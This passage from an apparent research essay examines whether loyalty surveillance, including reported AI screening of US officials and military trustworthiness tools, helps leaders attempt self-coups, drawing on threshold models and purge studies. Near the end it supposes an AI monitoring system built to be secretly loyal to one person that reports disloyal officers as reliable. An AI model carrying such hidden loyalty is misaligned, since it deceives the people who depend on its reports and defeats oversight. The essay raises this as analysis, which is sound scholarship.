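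Two sources told CBS News that nobody failed the questions about leaking. Classified details had reached the press, so either the leaker was not tested or the test missed them. The testing also did not stop officials from talking, since anonymous sources told reporters about it.

Suspicion has since spread to the administration's own appointees, whose superiors evidently weren't convinced they were reliable even though they had been chosen for their politics. Raw Story's *Trump appointees face 'highly unusual' threat as DOJ hunts for a leaker* (2026) and McHardy's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (2026) both reported that in November 2026 Jordan Fox, the attorney general's chief of staff, threatened the Justice Department's political appointees with lie detector tests to find a suspected leaker.

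Some officials have lost their jobs without any test. Nine former FBI employees are suing to get their jobs back after the bureau fired them in February 2026. They had worked on the investigation into classified documents at Trump's Florida estate. According to the Associated Press' *FBI agents and analysts fired for roles in Trump classified files probe* (2026), they argue that they had not volunteered for the case and that their superiors "incorrectly presumed to know" their political convictions. Patel has told Congress that the employees he fired had "weaponized" the bureau. The lawsuit's claims are unproven, but if they are right, the FBI made much the same mistake as the users of the FETÖ-Meter, who inferred an officer's politics from the posts he had held.

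### Reports of AI screening in US agencies

The evidence that US agencies used AI to find disloyal employees is weaker than the evidence about polygraphs. The first report, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, appeared in April 2025. Two people said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE, the cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, was using AI to monitor staff communications, including Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. Reuters could not confirm that anyone had switched on such a system. The EPA replied that it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE", and did not directly address surveillance.

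One manager reportedly warned staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Such a warning can silence people whether or not the software exists. If it does exist, their silence would also make the data it collects less reliable. According to Reuters, DOGE's own staff were using Signal, an app that can make messages disappear.

The second report, published by The Washington Post in July 2025, concerned the Director's Initiatives Group, a task force set up by Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. Citing unnamed sources, the Post reported that the group had asked the CIA, the National Security Agency and others for emails and chat logs, so that AI could search them for employees working against the administration's agenda. The attempt had not yet succeeded, according to Marcus's summary in The Independent. The administration rejected the report. *Director's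 Initiatives Group (DIG)*, a page from Gabbard's office (ODNI), gives the group's aims as investigating the "weaponization" of intelligence, rooting out politicisation and exposing leaks. Lofgren and Raskin, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote with colleagues to the intelligence agencies' inspector general that the plan could lead to political screening of career staff.

No public finding has settled the matter. Gabbard told Reuters in February 2026 that she had wound the group down and that it had always been temporary. Two sources told Reuters that mistakes had contributed to the decision, including wrongly linking a federal security worker to pipe bombs planted in Washington in January 2021 (*Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force*, 2026). Gabbard's office denied any mistake and said it had a legal duty to pass on a whistleblower's allegation. Nobody has said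 that AI produced the worker's name.

No AI appears to have been involved in the one confirmed case of staff losing their jobs over their messages. Gabbard said in February 2025 that she had fired more than 100 intelligence officers from 15 agencies over chats on a classified network about sexual themes and gender transition surgery, according to Government Executive (2025). A conservative magazine had exposed the chats. Gabbard's office then planned to search the network's top secret section for leakers.

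The Pentagon has gone further towards automated judgments of character, though it now disowns part of the work. For *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) obtained slides on tools that analyse text, voices and faces to estimate a person's trustworthiness. Scientists, lawyers and auditors objected that these methods lack scientific support and would compound errors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, then said that its research on modernising the polygraph included no large language models and no analysis of voices or facial expressions. It did not address other models in the slides, which scan speech and writing for signs of deception.

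The same agency has moved nearly $8 million into a platform that would combine reports of insider threats, alerts from continuous vetting and analysis of personnel data, according to Biometric Update. Of the American projects, this looks most like an attempt to estimate future risk. But an insider threat usually means a spy, a leaker or someone violent, and an officer who would refuse an unlawful order may be none of these.

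### Why a successful programme might stay hidden

South Korea's files on generals are the only records discussed here that prosecutors have tied to a self-coup attempt, and those charges concern documents that human staff compiled. No one has exposed an AI system guiding a self-coup, but this is only moderately reassuring. A security service that could forecast its officers' behaviour would have good reason to keep it secret, while failures produce exiles, lawsuits and anonymous complaints, so researchers are likely to see more of the failures. Sania and colleagues, for example, could study only AI systems with enough public documentation in English, and they acknowledge gaps in what is known about covert ones.

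The known programmes also used mostly old technology, so their errors are a limited guide to what the AI of late 2026 could do. A better model might not have misread language grades, but it would have been less help against the naval officers who may have been settling scores or the Chinese officials who could switch the system off.

Merging government records is probably the easiest part for other states to copy. Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* cites an Atlantic Council report on combining administrative databases into a kind of "loyalty index". That index concerns citizens, but tax, bank and phone records cover officers too, and Turkey's navy used bank and phone data similarly.

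As far as anyone has described them, all these programmes dealt with which individuals to dismiss, investigate, question or pass over for promotion. They are therefore evidence about choosing targets, and none is known to have helped a leader decide when to attempt a self-coup.

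## Does knowing who would refuse change the outcome?

Every known programme for monitoring loyalty either misjudged people or was never shown to have judged them correctly. A leader with a programme that worked would know which commanders would refuse an unlawful order and in what circumstances, and could call off an attempt that was going to fail. To turn a likely failure into a success, though, the leader would have to change who commands or how commanders behave, and other officers would respond to that.

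### How one commander can decide what ten do

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gives each person in a crowd a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. The same model can describe refusal. Suppose ten commanders receive an unlawful order and can see what the others do. One will refuse even if nobody else does, so his threshold is 0. Another will refuse once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to one who needs nine refusals. The first refusal leads to the second, those two lead to the third, and eventually all ten refuse.

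If the leader replaces the commander who would refuse alone with one who would refuse only after another had, nobody will refuse first and all ten will obey. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, so the commanders as a group are hardly more loyal than before.

This is about the strongest case for loyalty surveillance. A single transfer turns complete failure into complete success, but only if the leader knows whom to transfer. Knowing the general mood in the high command would not be enough.

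The success is also fragile, as the table shows. If the leader has misjudged the replacement, and that person would refuse even if no one else did, all ten refuse again.

| Change to the original ten commanders | Number who refuse |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| The one who would refuse alone now needs one other | 0 |
| The leader makes that replacement but misjudges the new commander, who would refuse alone | 10 |
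| The one who needed one other now needs two | 1 |
| The one who needed five others would now never refuse | 5 |

Even if the leader judges all ten commanders correctly, that may not be enough, because the first refusal could come from outside the group. If two commanders are waiting for one example of refusal, a police chief who lets legislators into parliament could start the sequence of refusals. So could a false rumour that a unit has turned back.

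The model also suggests that a leader deciding when to act needs to know more than the overall level of support. Suppose the ten commanders who matter are drawn at random from an officer corps in which thresholds from 0 to 9 are equally common. About 35% of the time, none of the ten would refuse alone, so nobody refuses. About 24% of the time, all ten refuse. A leader who knew the exact distribution of thresholds in the officer corps could still face either result. Granovetter did a similar calculation for crowds of 100 drawn from the same city and found that in just over half of them, at most one person would riot.

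In another of his examples, the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people riot while the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, stays below roughly 12.2. Once it passes that point, the number jumps to nearly 100. A leader who slightly underestimated how much officers' thresholds varied could expect six refusals and get nearly 100.

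Real officers don't have fixed thresholds, and they often learn what others are doing late or not at all. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers in his model, the riot that had drawn in all 100 people usually shrank to one person. A threshold also combines convictions, fears and hopes of gain, so two officers with the same threshold may have very different politics. An officer's threshold could change within an hour if the order changed from guarding a building to dragging legislators out of it. If officers mainly want to be on the winning side, as Singh argues, a leader might change more minds by looking like the winner than by replacing anyone.

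### What a purge tells the other officers

Real officers react when a leader replaces a commander, unlike the nine remaining commanders in the model. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) describes several dismissals that provoked the revolt they were meant to prevent. President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters ignored the new chief's orders and controlled the main state buildings within 17 hours.

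Sudduth compares officers' chances of overthrowing a ruler now and later to explain when the ruler can purge them without provoking a coup. Suppose officers have a 20% chance of success today and, without a purge, would have a 40% chance next year. They will tolerate a purge that cuts next year's chance to 20%, because waiting leaves them no worse off than rebelling now. A purge that would cut it to 10% gives them a reason to strike immediately. If their chances next year would be no better than today's even without a purge, they will not tolerate any purge. Rulers should therefore purge when the danger of a coup is temporarily low, although they need a purge most when it is high.

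Sudduth collected news reports on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. The leaders purged military rivals in 320 of their combined 3,200 years in power. Those who had taken power in a coup purged most in their first few years, when everyone had just seen how much armed support they had, while those who had come to power in other ways purged least at the start. Leaders also purged more often when the estimated risk of a successful coup fell below its usual level in their country.

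If Sudduth is right, knowing who would refuse helps a leader decide whom to target only when the leader can safely act on it. Surveillance could help a leader recognise when it is safe, but it would do little for a president who faces impeachment next week, because new commanders need time to gain control of their units. Several presidents whose self-coups failed were in roughly this position. However, Sudduth's evidence comes only from dictatorships, and elected presidents can often retire generals lawfully without provoking a revolt. Fujimori did so before his self-coup, although one of the retired generals later tried to overthrow him.

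Recent work on failed coups also suggests that opportunity matters. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, studied dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 and found that leaders who survived a coup attempt often concentrated power quickly afterwards. After a failed coup in 1975, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya cut the ruling council from twelve members to five. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, finds that dictators also do more counterbalancing after failed coups, though the effect is moderate. Counterbalancing is a common form of coup-proofing in which a ruler divides the armed forces into rival bodies that can check each other.

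Timoneda and colleagues argue that a ruler learns who is loyal from a failed coup, which supports the view that such knowledge is valuable. But a failed coup also discourages the remaining rivals and gives the ruler an excuse to act, while a surveillance report would provide only the information. Timoneda and colleagues also warn that purges can alienate uninvolved elites and still miss some of the conspirators.

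Rulers may not need secret information to choose whom to purge. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, followed 572 members of 16 ruling bodies, a non-random sample that included the Soviet Politburo and Chile's military junta. Rulers purged 32% of the members who were there when the regime began, but only 11% of those who joined later. These founding members usually have followers of their own and know one another well, so they are better able to resist. Goldring and Matthews suggest that rulers use founding membership as a rule of thumb for who is dangerous, which they can do without surveillance.

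Rulers also seem to worry about how the people they don't purge will react. Half of the purged founders went to prison, which Goldring and Matthews see as a way to stop them plotting while frightening others less than executions would. By one estimate, Francisco Macías Nguema, who ruled Equatorial Guinea, had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared he would be next and overthrew him in 1979.

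Some removals cause less alarm because armies routinely move officers around and, as Baturo and Olar point out, it isn't always clear whether a reshuffle is a reward, a punishment or neither. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that purging high-ranking officers could even deter later unrest by showing that a regime can identify and remove powerful opponents. A leader would therefore need to predict how the other officers would interpret a dismissal, which is harder than predicting whether one officer would refuse an order.

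Even a purge that provokes no backlash can leave the leader with worse subordinates. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, warns that leaders who fire their top generals may sabotage their own military. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, argue that repression raises the stakes for a ruler, who then cares more about loyalty than competence. Better-informed subordinates lose the chance to stop a disastrous decision. Attempting a self-coup that will probably fail is one such decision, and screening for loyalty could remove the people most likely to warn the leader.

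### Depending on the people who run the surveillance

Leaders cannot monitor several hundred officers themselves, so they depend on whoever does it for them. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) model a ruler who relies on a security agency to stop opponents from organising but cannot fully control it. The agency can enrich itself through what they call "politics", using political influence to take some of the benefits of power from the ruler, or through "corruption", making money in ways that don't reduce the ruler's share.

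Contrary to what one might expect, both the ruler and the agency do better in the model when the agency can profit only through politics and not through corruption, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power. Opportunities for corruption do more harm than political ones because they distort the agency's incentives to prevent threats. Plausibly, officials who live on bribes have less at stake in the ruler's survival than officials who can profit only by taking from the ruler.

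The head of a security service with a file on every general could take money to keep damaging entries out, or could use the files to build a following like the one Montesinos had in Peru. Spending more on surveillance would not necessarily help. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) presents a model that links higher security spending to weaker repressive capacity when corruption and similar problems within the security services grow.

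South Korea is the starkest example of this dependence. President Park Chung Hee carried out a self-coup in October 1972, declaring martial law and dissolving the National Assembly. On 26 October 1979, Kim Jae-gyu, head of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, shot him dead. Park was unlikely to get a warning about Kim from the agency Kim led. Less than two months later, General Chun Doo-hwan, the head of military counterintelligence, seized power.

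Whatever his motive, Kim was in charge of finding the president's enemies and had the access and the weapon to kill him. That motive is still in dispute, although the state executed him in 1980. A court is retrying his case and will give its verdict on 16 December 2026. Prosecutors want the death sentence upheld and argue that Kim aimed at insurrection, citing plans for martial law and a revolutionary committee, according to 서울신문's *‘10·26 사건’ 김재규 재심 12월 선고…검찰 “내란 목적, 사형 유지해달라* (2026). His lawyers deny that he meant to subvert the constitution and say the original proceedings were unlawful, as 서울신문's *12월 결론 나오는 김재규 재심 주요 쟁점은… 당시 대법 ‘소수의견’ 힘 실리나* (2026) reports.

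AI might reduce a leader's dependence on an intelligence chief, because the leader could query a system directly. But the leader would then depend on the engineers who run it, as Gunitsky warns. A president can form an opinion of an intelligence chief's ambitions, and rival agencies may inform on him. It would be much harder to notice that a technician had removed six names from a list of suspected refusers.

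The system's supplier could cause similar problems. On AXRP, Davidson and his interviewer discussed AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person. A monitoring system built with such a loyalty could report disloyal officers as reliable. A supplier may also object to what a government wants to do, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the US Department of War in early 2026.

Technicians and suppliers are less dangerous than Kim or Chun in that they don't command armed men or have friends in charge of tank units. An engineer who deceived the president would usually need an officer's help to take advantage of it. AI therefore seems likely to shift the leader's dependence to technicians and suppliers rather than end it. The leader would have less reason to fear that the people running the surveillance would seize power, but more reason to fear that they would supply false information.

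### When officers know that someone may be listening

Surveillance can also prevent refusal even if the leader learns nothing from it. Suppose two commanders both think an order is unlawful, but each will refuse only if certain that the other will too. Both will refuse if they can discuss the order beforehand, but both will obey if they are afraid to raise the subject. The commanders only have to believe that somebody might record or analyse their conversations, even if nobody does.

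Ghana's senior officers were in a similar position before they found a pretext to meet and overthrew Acheampong. Dragu and Lupu (2023), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, note that digital technology can help people mobilise against a state but can also help the state stop them. Officers might use an encrypted app to compare their views safely, but not if they suspect that the security service can read their messages.

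Even an inaccurate surveillance system could stop officers from discussing their views with each other, if they believed it was accurate. This is a serious alternative to the claim that the leader mainly needs to know in advance who would refuse. Direct evidence about officers is thin, though, and people who have served together for twenty years may know each other's views without discussing them.

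Fear also makes it harder for the leader to identify true supporters. Suppose that 60 of 100 officers support the leader and 40 do not, and that 30 of the 40 complain to friends when they think nobody is listening. A leader who monitors them secretly will hear no complaints from 70 officers, of whom 60, or 86%, are supporters. Once the officers learn about the monitoring, perhaps only four still complain. The leader then hears no complaints from 96 officers, of whom only 63% are supporters. Loyal officers are worse off too, because the leader can't tell their professions of loyalty from those of officers who are pretending.

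Threatening officers individually has a similar drawback. Hubert and Little model a superior who holds compromising material on a subordinate. In some circumstances the material improves communication and leaves both better off, since the subordinate has more to lose by lying. But it might leak, and working for an organisation known to use such material may damage the subordinate's reputation. These risks can stop a subordinate who would otherwise have told the truth from reporting anything, so a general with useful doubts about a self-coup might keep them to himself.

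A leader therefore has to give up some of one benefit to get the other. Under secret monitoring, officers speak more frankly, but they can still agree among themselves to refuse. Open monitoring makes such agreements harder, but it also makes it harder for the leader to tell support from fear. Officers who obey out of fear may stop once a few colleagues refuse openly and go unpunished, because they can then see that others disagree without having to ask in private. The leader may have had no warning, because none of the fearful officers had dared to complain.
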